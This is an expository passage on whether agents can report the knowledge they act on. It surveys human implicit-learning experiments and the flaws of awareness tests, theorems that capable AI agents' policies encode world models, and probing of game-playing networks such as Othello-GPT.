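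Such a list leaves out the results of actions, as the table agent's did. Dienes's main complaint about the questionnaires is that, if steering the factory doesn't involve predicting its output, failing to predict it doesn't show whether people can report the knowledge they steer by. He showed that steering needn't involve prediction, using a small artificial network that linked situations to actions. Training strengthened or weakened each link according to whether the action brought the system nearer to its target. The network learned to control the tasks but could not predict their outputs, because it had no links for doing so. A second network, in which every unit was connected to every other, could have learned to do both, but in some conditions it too learned to steer while predicting poorly.

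### How much people can pass on

In *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?*, Marescaux (1997) found that people's knowledge of the sugar factory task is accessible to consciousness, at least as judged by verbal reports or direct tests. This contradicts the strongest claim in this literature, that people cannot put their control knowledge into words at all, and Marescaux found little support for the sharp split that earlier studies had claimed. Dienes and Berry similarly conclude that people do well on direct tests if the questions are about the knowledge they actually use, but they still think that people volunteer too little in free description to account for how well they perform.

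For people, the control tasks make a good case against the second premise of the four-step argument, that an agent holds its information in a form usable for other questions. Practice taught participants which response to make in situations they met repeatedly, but this helped little with other situations or with predicting the results of other responses. The case against the third premise, that the information reaches whatever produces the answers, is weaker. The best evidence against the third premise is the forty-trial delay before participants gave useful instructions, but the delay ended, and showing that people can't report what they know requires asking them about that specific knowledge.

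The halfway manager shows how much success can limit what a manager learns. Once output settles near the target, this manager sees only outputs of 8, 9, 10 and 11 and always responds to each with one particular workforce, which covers just four of the 144 combinations of output and workforce. The manager could hit the target five turns out of six for years without finding out what 300 workers would do. Trying it would answer the question but produce a bad turn, and a manager rewarded for each turn's result has no reason to try.

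## How to tell that knowledge cannot be reported

The manager of a sugar factory may give a wrong answer on a questionnaire, or no answer, for several reasons. The manager may not know the answer, for example when asked how much sugar 300 workers would make without ever having tried that number. The experimenter may have asked about something the manager never used, or asked in a way that made the answer hard to give. Or the manager may have the information and act on it, but be unable to say it. Only this last case would show that the manager has knowledge they can't report, and a wrong or missing answer doesn't distinguish it from the others.

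*The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes* describes how psychologists usually try to demonstrate unreportable knowledge. They measure participants' performance and participants' awareness of whatever the psychologists think drives it. If performance beats chance and awareness doesn't, they conclude that people know something they can't report. Much of the dispute since the 1960s has been about whether the awareness measurement is any good.

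### Letter strings and moving lights

In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber had people memorize strings of letters that looked arbitrary but had all been generated by a small diagram of points and arrows. Each arrow is labeled with a letter, and following the arrows from the start to an exit spells out a string. Psychologists call the diagram an artificial grammar and the strings it can produce grammatical. One such grammar, used in several later experiments, produces MVT and VXVT but never MXVT.

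Reber then asked people to sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) reports that the participants sorted 79% of 44 strings correctly, while Dienes and Berry give the figure as 69%. The discrepancy matters little because guessing would give 50%. None of the participants could state the grammar. This part of the result has held up well. In *Which Neural Network Architecture matches Human Behavior in Artificial Grammar Learning?*, Alamia, Gauducheau and colleagues (2019) gave 30 people 480 strings from one of two similar grammars, with feedback after each string. All 30 failed to report any part of the rules.

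The other main experiment uses key presses. In a 1987 study by Mary Jo Nissen and Peter Bullemer, a light appeared at one of four positions on a screen, and the participant pressed the key below it as fast as possible. For some participants, the order of positions repeated every ten lights. They quickly got faster, then slowed sharply when the order became random.

Nissen and Bullemer found the same improvement in patients with amnesia, who have great difficulty remembering recent events. Knowlton, Ramus and Squire found in 1992 that amnesic patients also sorted new letter strings almost as well as other people (63% correct against 67%), but were clearly worse at recognising the strings they had studied (62% against 72%).

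Shanks and St. John think the patients are mostly irrelevant to whether people have knowledge they can't report, because a person can forget learning something and still be able to state it. Most people know that Paris is the capital of France but can't remember learning it. A patient who doesn't recognise a string may still be able to say that M never comes before X.

### Asking about what people actually learned

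Shanks and St. John set two conditions for concluding that people have learned something without being aware of it. One is the information criterion, which requires that the experimenter be able to establish that what the awareness test measures "is indeed the information responsible for performance changes." Otherwise people may have improved by learning something else, which they could have reported if anyone had asked.

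Suppose someone has studied only three strings, MVT, VXV and MTTV, and has noticed which pairs of letters appear side by side: MV, VT, VX, XV, MT, TT and TV. They know nothing about the diagram. They accept a new string if all its pairs are familiar and reject it otherwise.

| New string | Its pairs | Decision from pairs | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| VXVT | VX, XV, VT | accept | accept |
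| MXVT | MX, XV, VT | reject | reject |
| MVXV | MV, VX, XV | accept | reject |

This person sorts two of the three strings correctly. If the experimenter asks for the rules of the grammar, the person will say they don't know any, and the experimenter may conclude that the person learned the grammar unconsciously. But if the experimenter asks whether M can come just before X, the person will say no.

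Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, tested whether people sort strings this way. Some students studied whole strings, while others studied only a list of the separate letter pairs, from which nobody could learn the full grammar. On new strings, the whole-string students were right 59.3% of the time and the pair students 61.0%. These figures leave out strings with an illegal first letter, which the pair students could not spot. With those strings included, the whole-string students did somewhat better, so they had learned at least which letters can begin a string.

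A second experiment used ungrammatical strings like the last two in the table. Perruchet and Pacteau took the percentage of ungrammatical strings that students rejected and subtracted the percentage of grammatical strings they wrongly rejected, so guessing scores zero. Students scored 19.6 on strings containing an impossible pair but only 7.0 on strings with a possible pair in the wrong place.

In a third experiment, students studied whole strings and then rated all 25 possible pairs for whether they had seen them. Perruchet and Pacteau simulated sorting from each student's ratings by rejecting any string that contained a pair the student hadn't recognised. The simulated score on the ordinary test was 18.9, close to the 17.2 that real students had scored. The match is slightly less impressive because the researchers adjusted the cut-off for "recognised" after fixed cut-offs had produced too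 many or too few rejections. It still suggests that the students could report, one pair at a time, most of what they needed to sort the strings.

Experiments with the moving light have the same problem. In 1989 Willingham, Nissen and Bullemer studied people who noticed no pattern or could give at most three of its positions. Their presses still became nearly 100 milliseconds faster. But in a repeating order of ten lights, some positions come up more often than others, and a person can get faster by keeping a finger ready for the common ones. Shanks, Green and Kolodny compared the repeating order with an irregular one that had the same frequencies. Dienes and Berry report that people unaware of the pattern then showed no advantage from the repetition. This suggests they could not describe the order because they hadn't learned it.

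Pairs and frequencies don't explain everything. The score of 7.0 for misplaced pairs is low but reliably above zero. In 1994, Reed and Johnson used a sequence in which only the two preceding positions together predicted the next, and people learned that too. People who have studied whole strings can also sort strings from the same grammar in new symbols, but people who have studied only pairs cannot. In one experiment, studying letters helped people sort sequences of musical tones. Shanks and St. John reply that the gain with tones was only about five percentage points, and that something simple could produce it, such as noticing that a string never begins with a doubled letter. People might well be able to report that if an experimenter asked about it.

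### Making the question as easy as the task

Shanks and St. John's sensitivity criterion requires an awareness test to be "sensitive to all of the relevant conscious knowledge." It is very hard to prove that a test has missed none of this knowledge, so they also accept showing that the awareness test is at least as sensitive as the performance test. The best way to show this is to give people the same cues in both tests and change only the instructions.

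Asking people to describe the rules is far from enough to show that they can't report what they know. They can see the strings when they sort them, and the lights and keyboard when they press keys, but they must describe what they learned from memory. They may also leave out fragments they remember because they think the experimenter wants rules. In *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991) asked people to write down how they had sorted the strings, then used those descriptions to sort the strings again. The descriptions gave the right answer 53% of the time, compared with 63% for the people themselves. But when the researchers showed the same people the beginning of a string and asked which letters could come next, their answers were good enough to account for their sorting.

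In 1984, Dulany, Carlson and Dewey asked people to mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong. The accuracy predicted from these marks did not fall significantly short of people's actual accuracy in sorting the strings. If the researchers had asked people only to state the rules, this knowledge would have looked unreportable.

Even a well-designed test can miss what people know if they don't try. Reed and Johnson found that participants in a key-pressing experiment could not tell the order they had practised from other orders. When Shanks and Johnstone repeated the procedure and paid people for every correct answer, recognition was very high. Perruchet, in his review chapter *Implicit Learning*, says that the payment was the only difference. He adds that experimenters often give the awareness test last, when people have had time to forget, and that the many similar wrong sequences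 in the test may confuse them.

Lewicki and colleagues devised a task whose results are harder to explain away. Participants look for a target digit on a screen divided into four quadrants, in sets of seven trials. The target appears alone on the first six trials and among 35 other digits on the seventh. Its positions on four of the first six trials determine its position on the seventh. After thousands of trials, participants found the target faster, but none could state any of the rules.

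That result alone means the study fails the information criterion, because Lewicki's team counted only complete sequences as knowledge. The sixth position helps predict the seventh, so someone who had learned only that would get faster but be counted as unaware. But in Michael Stadler's 1989 version, people saw the six easy trials and predicted the seventh position. They were right 24% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Shanks and St. John accept that this test met both criteria, and Dienes and Berry call it the one result that doesn't fit their conclusion that suitable questions bring out what people have learned. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true rate could be as high as 31%, so the result would be stronger if we knew how accurately someone would have to predict to get faster by the amount observed.

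Passing an awareness test isn't conclusive either. People may pick out a familiar sequence because it feels easier to take in, without having access to the information that guided their performance. They can also be aware of a pattern that influences them without using that awareness. For example, adults tend to draw a circle clockwise if they start near the bottom and anticlockwise if they start near the top. Vinter and Perruchet guided people to draw the opposite way, and this changed how they drew freely afterwards. Someone who had noticed the reversal could have reported it correctly, but knowing about it would have given them no reason to draw differently.

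### Correct answers that feel like guesses

Dienes and Berry largely agree that well-aimed questions reveal what people have learned about grammars and sequences. They call chance performance on a direct test the objective threshold, and they find no convincing evidence that people's knowledge of grammars falls below it. They defend unconscious knowledge in the weaker sense of knowledge below the subjective threshold, which people can use to answer correctly without knowing that they have it.

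Two criteria test whether people have knowledge they cannot report. The guessing criterion checks whether the answers people described as pure guesses beat chance. People meet the zero-correlation criterion if they are no more confident when right than when wrong. In a 1995 study by Dienes and others, people sorted strings with accuracy well above chance even when they believed they were guessing. These guesses made up about a third of all responses.

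How people study also affects how much they know about their own knowledge. Chan found in 1992 that confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.20 among people who had memorized strings and 0.54 among people who had looked for rules, though the two groups sorted equally well. In the 1995 study, producing random numbers while sorting made people less accurate when they had some confidence in their answers, but not when they were guessing. This difference is the best reason to think that the subjective threshold separates two kinds of knowledge rather than marking an arbitrary point on a scale of confidence.

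Dienes and Berry also argue that implicit knowledge is harder to carry over to related tasks. People who learn a grammar in one set of letters usually do worse when the letters change, though still better than chance. Performance fell in one study when strings of digits, such as 4836, were replaced by the words for those digits, and in another when sequences switched between colours and their names. Anyone who knows the rule as a fact about the sequence should find these translations trivial.

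Limited transfer is evidence against the second premise of the four-step argument, that an agent holds its information in a form it can use for other questions. It also makes it harder to argue against the third premise, that the information reaches whatever produces the answers. If people's knowledge is partly tied to how the training material looked, a question in words may fail to elicit it for the same reason that changed letters do. A fair test of whether people can report what they know should therefore present the material as they first saw it.

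Even if the evidence for a subjective threshold is sound, people who "guess" correctly have reportable knowledge, if that means knowledge they can state correctly when asked a clear question. They lack confidence in it, which may be why so many of Berry and Broadbent's participants left the open question blank. Listeners would probably discount their answers too. But asking for a best guess would recover much of what they know, so their knowledge isn't inaccessible in the way that "can't be put into words" suggests.

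The evidence isn't entirely sound, though. A cautious person may call a weak hunch a guess, and the results also depend on how people report their confidence. Tunney and Shanks (2003) had people sort strings in new symbols and found, as Dienes and Altmann had, that confidence rated on a scale from 50 to 100 was unrelated to accuracy. But in several separate experiments, people who could choose only between two levels of confidence were more confident when they were right. Perruchet concludes that no known procedure reproducibly meets either subjective criterion.

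### How a weak test creates a gap

Claims of unreportable knowledge depend partly on a negative result, which is finding nothing on the awareness test. Discover's *Evidence for "Unconscious Learning" Questioned* points out that scientists usually hold positive results to a higher standard than negative ones. A positive result must have less than a 5% chance of arising if there is no real effect, but a negative result doesn't have to come from a study that would probably have detected a real effect. This convention normally makes researchers more cautious, but it makes them less cautious when a negative result is part of their claim.

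Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, raise similar objections to claims that unconscious factors shape people's decisions. They call for reliable, sensitive measures of awareness that target information relevant to the behaviour and are taken as soon after it as possible. In a commentary, Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that these studies are only as convincing as their awareness measures, and add that the field has perverse incentives of its own. One might be to use a poor awareness test, since that makes a striking result more likely.

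Small samples are a large part of why awareness tests can miss knowledge that people have. Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, reviewed 73 studies of a task in which people search cluttered displays for a target. People find the target faster in displays that repeat, but in awareness tests afterwards they often seem unable to tell repeated displays from new ones. The studies contained 181 analyses of these tests. Across those with enough information to pool, people scored an average of 0.31 standard deviations above chance (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.37).

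A study with 20 participants has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect that small. It would need more than 80 participants for a four-in-five chance. So typical small studies would usually find "no awareness" even if participants had some. *Unconscious or underpowered?* reports the same pattern for a task in which the target appears more often in one part of the screen. The combined experiments show signs of awareness that the individual experiments were far too small to detect.

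These pooled results show that participants know something about the displays, but that knowledge may not fully explain how much faster they get. They could also have some knowledge they can't report.

An unreliable awareness test can also suggest a gap between performance and reportable knowledge where none exists. Suppose 100 people have all learned a sequence equally well, so that each presses keys 30 milliseconds faster and has a 60% chance of answering any yes-or-no question about it correctly. If everyone answers ten questions, about 37 people will get five or fewer right by chance, which is no better than guessing. An experimenter who classifies these 37 as "unaware" will find that they are still 30 milliseconds faster, like everyone else, and may conclude that people can learn the sequence without being able to report anything about it.

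Only bad luck distinguishes the 37 from the others. If they took the test again, they would average six out of ten. With 100 questions instead of ten, only about three people would score 50 or below and be classed as "unaware". In 1993, Willingham, Greeley and Bardone selected people this way and found that participants at chance on a recognition test had still learned the order of the lights. In *The theologian and the black cat in a dark room*, Morey discusses a paper by Shanks on this error and suggests modelling performance across the whole range of awareness, instead of looking only at people who score near zero.

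Noise also weakens correlations. The correlation that an experimenter should expect between two tests is

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

where a test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. Suppose performance and report draw on exactly the same knowledge, so that the true correlation is 1. If the performance test has a reliability of 0.5 and the awareness test 0.2, the expected correlation is √0.1, or about 0.32. With 30 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to count as statistically significant. The experimenter would probably report that performance and awareness were unrelated.

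Vadillo, Malejka and colleagues (2021), in *Raising awareness about measurement error in research on unconscious mental processes*, warn against inferring from missing correlations that knowledge cannot be reported. Dienes and Shanks, who had disagreed about unconscious learning in the 1990s, co-wrote the paper. Shanks and Perruchet had already shown in 2002 that a model with a single memory and independent noise in each test could reproduce a gap they had found between key-pressing speed and recognition.

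None of this proves that people can report everything they know. Perruchet says the evidence also doesn't justify concluding that people must be aware of a structure to benefit from it. For now, researchers' views depend on where they put the burden of proof. Arthur Reber argued that we should presume learning is unconscious because unconscious learning evolved first. Shanks and Newell reject the idea that researchers should have to prove conscious influences exist.

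The neuroscientist P. J. Reber (2013) traces much of the controversy over implicit memory to defining it by what it lacks, either conscious awareness or dependence on the brain's medial temporal lobe system. He considers the brain-based definition precise, but it doesn't directly explain how implicit and explicit memory work differently. It also doesn't establish what a given person could report, which we can learn only by asking them a good question.

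### A checklist for claims of performance without report

A claim that someone performs well using knowledge they cannot report should meet these conditions:

1. The experimenter has identified the information that drives the performance, and has shown that something simpler, such as letter pairs or frequencies, would not produce the same score.
2. The awareness test asks for that information, and gives credit for fragments of it.
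3. The test offers the same cues as the task, comes during the task or soon after it, and gives people a reason to try.
4. The test has enough questions and participants to detect the amount of knowledge that the performance requires. A score that merely fails to differ from chance is not enough.
5. If the claim is about "unaware" people, they still score at chance on a second test that played no part in selecting them.
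6. The claim specifies whether people answer wrongly or answer correctly while believing that they are guessing.

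## What success at many goals proves about a policy

A sugar-factory manager with a single production target can hit it for years and learn little about the factory. If the owner can instead demand any output, or any series of outputs, remembering what worked for 9,000 tons is no longer enough, and the manager seems to need to know how the factory responds. The first premise of the four-step argument, that success requires information about the environment, is most plausible in this form, and researchers have proved a version of it for artificial agents.

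### An older theorem and its title

The idea that control requires a model is old. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) presented a theorem about regulators, which are devices that keep a system steady. They claim in the abstract that if a regulator is as successful and as simple as possible, its structure must match that of the system it controls, though the title omits the simplicity condition.

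The proof supports a weaker conclusion than either version. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that it technically shows only that some optimal regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. That response could be the same for every state. If a greenhouse's temperature is steadiest with the vents shut in all weather, a device that keeps them shut satisfies the theorem, but nobody could learn anything about the greenhouse by studying the device. According to the essay *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, the proof's meaning is debated, and the original paper never clearly states what it shows.

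In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a robot can behave intelligently by reacting to it, without any explicit representation. Richens and colleagues proved their 2025 theorem partly to answer him.

### Reading a probability off an agent's choices

The theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions. It sees the full state and always takes the same action given the same history and goal.

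The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. These can form a chain in which the agent must complete each sub-goal before the next, and the depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain. A goal can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair would probably fail and an engineer is nearby, the robot should look for the engineer. Its choice therefore shows which option is more likely to work, and the whole proof depends on such choices.

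The hall with two buttons can serve as an example, with a few changes. After each press the agent returns to the hall, where the light is again green or red at random. When the light is green, button B now opens the pantry door only 70% of the time. An outsider wants to work out that 70% figure from the agent's policy alone.

The light is red, and the outsider sets this goal. Either press A now, and then have the pantry door open at most k times in the next five presses of B on green, or press B now, and then have it open more than k times. The first press doesn't affect the later ones. It only commits the agent to one of two bets, whose chances of success depend on k:

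| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better first press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.998 | B |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.97 | B |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.84 | B |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.53 | B |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.17 | A |

The outsider raises k one step at a time and notes where the agent switches from B to A. The best possible agent switches at k = 4. The outsider estimates the probability by subtracting one half from this k and dividing by the number of attempts, which gives 3.5/5 = 0.7.

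With five attempts, the estimate is exact only by luck, because the best agent would also switch at 4 if the true probability were anywhere from 0.69 to 0.87. The method works because the agent switches at the median number of openings, which is always close to the number of attempts times the probability. More attempts therefore give a finer estimate. The outsider never has to watch a door, since the agent's first press reveals its bet. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the entire transition function.

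Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues allow a failure rate δ. The agent's chance of achieving any goal up to the given depth must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.2, an agent could switch at k = 3, because 0.47 is more than 80% of 0.53, and the outsider would then estimate 0.5. It couldn't switch at k = 2 or wait beyond k = 4, because the worse bet's chance would then be less than 80% of the better bet's.

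### How accurate the recovered model must be

Theorem 1 covers any agent with a failure rate of at most δ on all goals up to depth n, where n is greater than 1. If P is a true transition probability and P̂ is the outsider's estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for reaching the state and taking the action and one for the outcome, and the first press uses one more. Depth 51 therefore allows 25 attempts. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0, the bound at that depth is 0.10, which equals the standard error of the proportion of heads in 25 tosses of a fair coin. At depth 201 the bound is 0.05.

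A high failure rate weakens the bound but doesn't remove it. For an agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.9), the bound is 0.32 at depth 51 and doesn't fall to 0.10 until depth 501. So even if an agent does badly at very long goals, its policy must encode the environment quite accurately, as long as the agent does at least that well on all of them.

The guarantee is much less useful for rare events. For P = 0.01 and δ = 0, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability itself. Suppose button B sets off a fire alarm on 1% of presses. The chance of no alarm in 50 presses is 0.605, so the best agent bets on no alarm, as it would if B never set off the alarm. With bets of this form, the 1% chance doesn't change the agent's choice until there are 69 presses. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with limited depth or some failures may not need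 to learn unlikely transitions.

The theorem also doesn't cover anything irreversible, because its proof relies on repeatedly trying the same action from the same state. A coding agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't return to the earlier state. This gap matters because rare and irreversible results are often the ones people most want an agent to know about.

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount. They used a simpler procedure, in which agents choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. For example, an agent might prefer three openings in a row to a single failure, but a single failure to four openings. If it chooses well, P, the probability of an opening, must lie between 0.68 and 0.72.

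At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so Theorem 1 gave no guarantee for these agents. With goals up to depth 50, the procedure still recovered the probabilities with an average error of 0.157 for the agents with the least training and 0.034 for those with the most. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth that an agent could handle with an average failure rate of 4%.

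Giving the same agent longer goals soon stopped reducing the error much. For the best-trained agents, the average error was 0.066 at depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600. Each agent planned with an explicit model it had built from its exploration. The error probably levelled off because longer goals recovered that model more precisely, including its mistakes. The experiment is good evidence that the procedure tolerates imperfect agents. It isn't evidence that training without an explicit model puts one into the policy, because every agent already had an explicit model.

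Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that a low average failure rate is enough, which helps explain why the experiment worked despite the complete failures. The proof treats each goal as a bet. If one side of a bet wins 75% of the time and the agent's chance of winning is within 10% of the best possible, the agent can choose the other side at most 15% of the time. Many such limits, averaged over bets that aren't close to even, restrict how wrong the recovered model can be.

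### Success that requires very little

Richens and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that if an agent makes the best choice for every goal about the next state but isn't competent at longer goals, nobody can use its policy to narrow down any transition probability. If pressing A opens the study door 90% of the time and pressing B opens it 20% of the time, the agent should press A. It should also press A if the figures are 51% and 50%, or 2% and 1%. These choices show which action is better but not by how much. Choices on longer goals reveal the size of a probability because the agent has to compare outcomes such as three openings in a row and one failure.

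Knowing which action is better still provides information about the environment, and Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. They treat all possible transition functions as equally likely, then ask how much one learns from being told which policy is best for a single reward. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 5²⁰ policies that assign one action to each state. Each is equally likely to be the best, so learning which one is best provides 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits. A full description of an environment that size takes 1,900 independent probabilities. The table agent's two lines provide two bits, one for each colour of the light.

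The amount of information is the same whether the agent maximises its reward over an unlimited future or over one step, provided that in the one-step case it could start in any state. A long horizon therefore isn't enough by itself. A chess program trained only to win has a goal many moves away, but that is its only goal, and an outsider can't ask it to bet on anything else. The same goes for a fielder who can only run to catch the ball. Recovering probabilities in the way Theorem 1 describes requires an agent that accepts many different goals, some of them long.

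### Random choices and hidden states

Many trained agents choose actions partly at random, and few see everything in their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

For agents that choose at random, the failure rate must be below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between the two bets, and then carries out its bet as well as possible, has at least half the best possible chance of success, but the outsider learns nothing from its choices. Below that limit, the agent must favour the better bet whenever the difference is large, so the outsider can look for the point where its preference changes. The resulting estimate is less precise than for an agent that never chooses at random. With 100 attempts, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.4, the guaranteed error is about 0.12 instead of 0.06.

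The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This seems to mean that an agent that can't tell where it is must still know how its world works. Cifuentes explains that the result holds because the goals refer to the real states and have no time limit. In the hall, an agent that couldn't see the light could press buttons at random and would eventually press B on green five times without noticing. It would need information only for its first press, which selects the bet. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent that always sees the same thing could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

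Nayebi does define goals by what the agent observes, and reaches a more cautious conclusion. Two environments with different hidden workings can produce the same observations, so good performance doesn't generally reveal the hidden transition function. It does require a certain amount of memory. If two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite, confident bets, an agent that doesn't distinguish them in memory will do badly on at least one.

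The blind agent also shows how unusual the theorem's goals are. Harwood and colleagues object that this class of goals "feels unnatural", and say that succeeding at it is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. This is a good objection, because people don't normally ask a robot to make a door open at most three times in five, and it isn't very surprising that an agent able to bet correctly on every transition has a policy that encodes the odds. In the theorem's defence, the goals are stated without probabilities, and the proof needs only a small set of goals for each transition. Cifuentes also proved that goals with two alternatives, such as a run of successes or a run of failures, are enough.

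Still, most agents succeed at ordinary tasks, which may require much less knowledge. The maintenance robot's choice depends on the odds of a successful repair only when the two options are fairly close. If an engineer always stands beside the machine, the robot can do its job perfectly without any information about repairs. Nayebi observes that no theorem of this type can show that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test.

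### Coping with a changed environment

An agent that can handle changes to its environment must encode more than an agent that can handle new goals. Richens and Everitt studied agents that learn of a change and must make good decisions immediately, without retraining. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To keep making good decisions after every such change, the doctor must know how treatments, diseases and symptoms affect one another.

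Their proof finds the point at which a change reverses the best decision. In a simple case, a doctor gains a point for treating a sick patient and loses a point for treating a healthy one, so treating everyone is worthwhile if more than half are sick. The doctor is told that an earlier drug cured a certain fraction of the sick. If 80% were sick before that drug, treatment stops being worthwhile once the drug has cured more than 37.5% of them, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. An outsider who sees the doctor's decision reverse at 37.5% can calculate that 80% were sick originally.

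Richens and Everitt combine changes to many variables to recover which variables influence which, and how strongly. They prove that for almost all decision problems of the type they consider, the best decisions under every such change determine a complete causal model of whatever affects the outcome. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best, the recovered model is slightly inaccurate and may miss weak causal links.

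The conditions are demanding. The agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable, and its decision can't affect the environment. Diagnosis meets the second condition, but running a sugar factory doesn't. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove that condition, which they say mainly simplifies the proofs.

Richens and colleagues explain why new environments require more knowledge than new goals. Suppose an agent observes at each step whether a patient has an infection and whether the patient has a fever. A transition function can predict both perfectly without settling whether the infection causes the fever. The agent can pursue any goal using those predictions, but if someone changes the environment by giving every patient a drug that suppresses fever, it needs to know which one causes the other. Nayebi proves that even an exact transition function can leave some counterfactual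 questions open, as with the sticking pantry door, so success with new goals or new environments doesn't settle all of them.

### Who can read the model

An agent could get all five bets about the pantry door right by using a table with five entries: B, B, B, B, A. The number 0.7 isn't in the table, and the agent cannot calculate it. The outsider can calculate it only by knowing which bet each entry belongs to and assuming that the agent bets well. A table covering every goal and history could satisfy the conditions of Theorem 1 without the agent working out what an action will do.

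The outsider's inference depends on the assumption that the agent bets well. If a faulty agent happened to have the same five entries in a hall where B never opened the pantry door, the outsider would again arrive at 0.7 and be completely wrong. As Harwood and colleagues point out, extracting the model requires both access to the policy and knowledge that it performs well. The agent itself may have no record of how well it performs.

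If a world model is anything from which one can compute what the environment will do, the policy of a sufficiently general agent contains one. The first premise of the four-step argument is true of such an agent, at least for transitions that aren't too rare. It doesn't follow that the agent holds the information in a form it can use for other questions, which is the second premise. Richens and colleagues say they proved that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. They hope outsiders will extract such models to make agents safer, which wouldn't require the agent to report anything.

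The extraction procedure resembles a good awareness test for people, which should offer the same cues as the task, but here the test and the task are identical. When the agent presses A or B, it is pursuing another goal, so a correct press is more evidence that it performs well and doesn't show that it can report anything.

An agent that could run its own policy on imaginary goals might be able to do the arithmetic on its own choices and state the result. A language-model agent may do something similar when it considers which of two plans it would choose and why. The theorem doesn't require this ability, and an agent that only looked up its actions in a table would not have it.

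The procedure can also miss information that an agent has. If a planner has an accurate model but makes mistakes when planning, it will bet badly, and the outsider will recover the wrong odds. Richens and colleagues suggest that in such cases researchers may do better by examining the network's internal activity than by watching its choices.

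## What game-playing networks encode and use

Researchers who study an artificial network can record every number it computes while choosing a move, change some of those numbers, and let the computation continue. A psychologist studying what a sugar-factory manager has learned can only ask questions or set more tasks. Researchers can therefore test part of the four-step argument's second premise without asking the agent anything, by looking for a piece of information inside the network and then checking whether the network uses it.

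### How to read a network and check the reading

When a network processes a game position, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one layer's activations contain a certain fact, such as who owns the disc on a given square. The researcher records the activations for thousands of positions, labels each position with the correct answer, and trains a probe to predict the label from the activations alone. The researcher then tests the probe on new positions. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which computes a score for each possible answer k,

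score(k) = wₖ · x + bₖ

and picks the answer with the highest score. Here x is the list of activations, and training sets the weights wₖ and the constant bₖ. A nonlinear probe is a small network in its own right.

A probe can be accurate even if the network has done nothing useful. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, point out that a network can't add information to its input and can only make what is already there easier to extract. An encrypted photograph contains everything in the original but is useless until decrypted, and a powerful enough probe might do the decrypting itself. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on an untrained network with random weights, or directly on the raw input. If that probe does just as well, the first probe's accuracy is no evidence that the trained network has computed anything useful.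 Training a probe to predict random labels shows whether it is powerful enough to fit arbitrary labels.

A probe that passes these controls shows that the network encodes the fact, but not that the network uses it. Suppose the table agent is a small network that receives a picture of the hall, including a clock on the wall. A probe might read the time from the network's activations even though the time doesn't affect which button the network chooses.

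Changing a network's activations can show whether it uses a fact that a probe can read from them. Suppose an agent presses A when a light is green and B when it is red. While the light is still green, a researcher changes the activations until the probe's output switches to red, then lets the network finish. If the agent presses B, it was using the information the probe found. If the network also encodes the time but doesn't use it to choose a button, changing the encoded time in the same way leaves the agent pressing A. The new behaviour has to match the change, because any large disturbance can make a network act differently.

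### A board worked out from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Working out which moves are legal therefore requires knowing the current board, which can change a lot in one turn.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the network learned to predict the next one. It never received the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction in new games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because when the researchers removed every game with one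 of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the network's error rate was still only 0.02% on games it had never seen.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes' error rates never fell below 20%. A nonlinear probe was wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% when trained on an untrained network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cautions that a nonlinear probe may have computed the board itself. The result from the untrained network makes this less likely, because that network's activations also carry traces of the moves and the probe couldn't turn them into a board.

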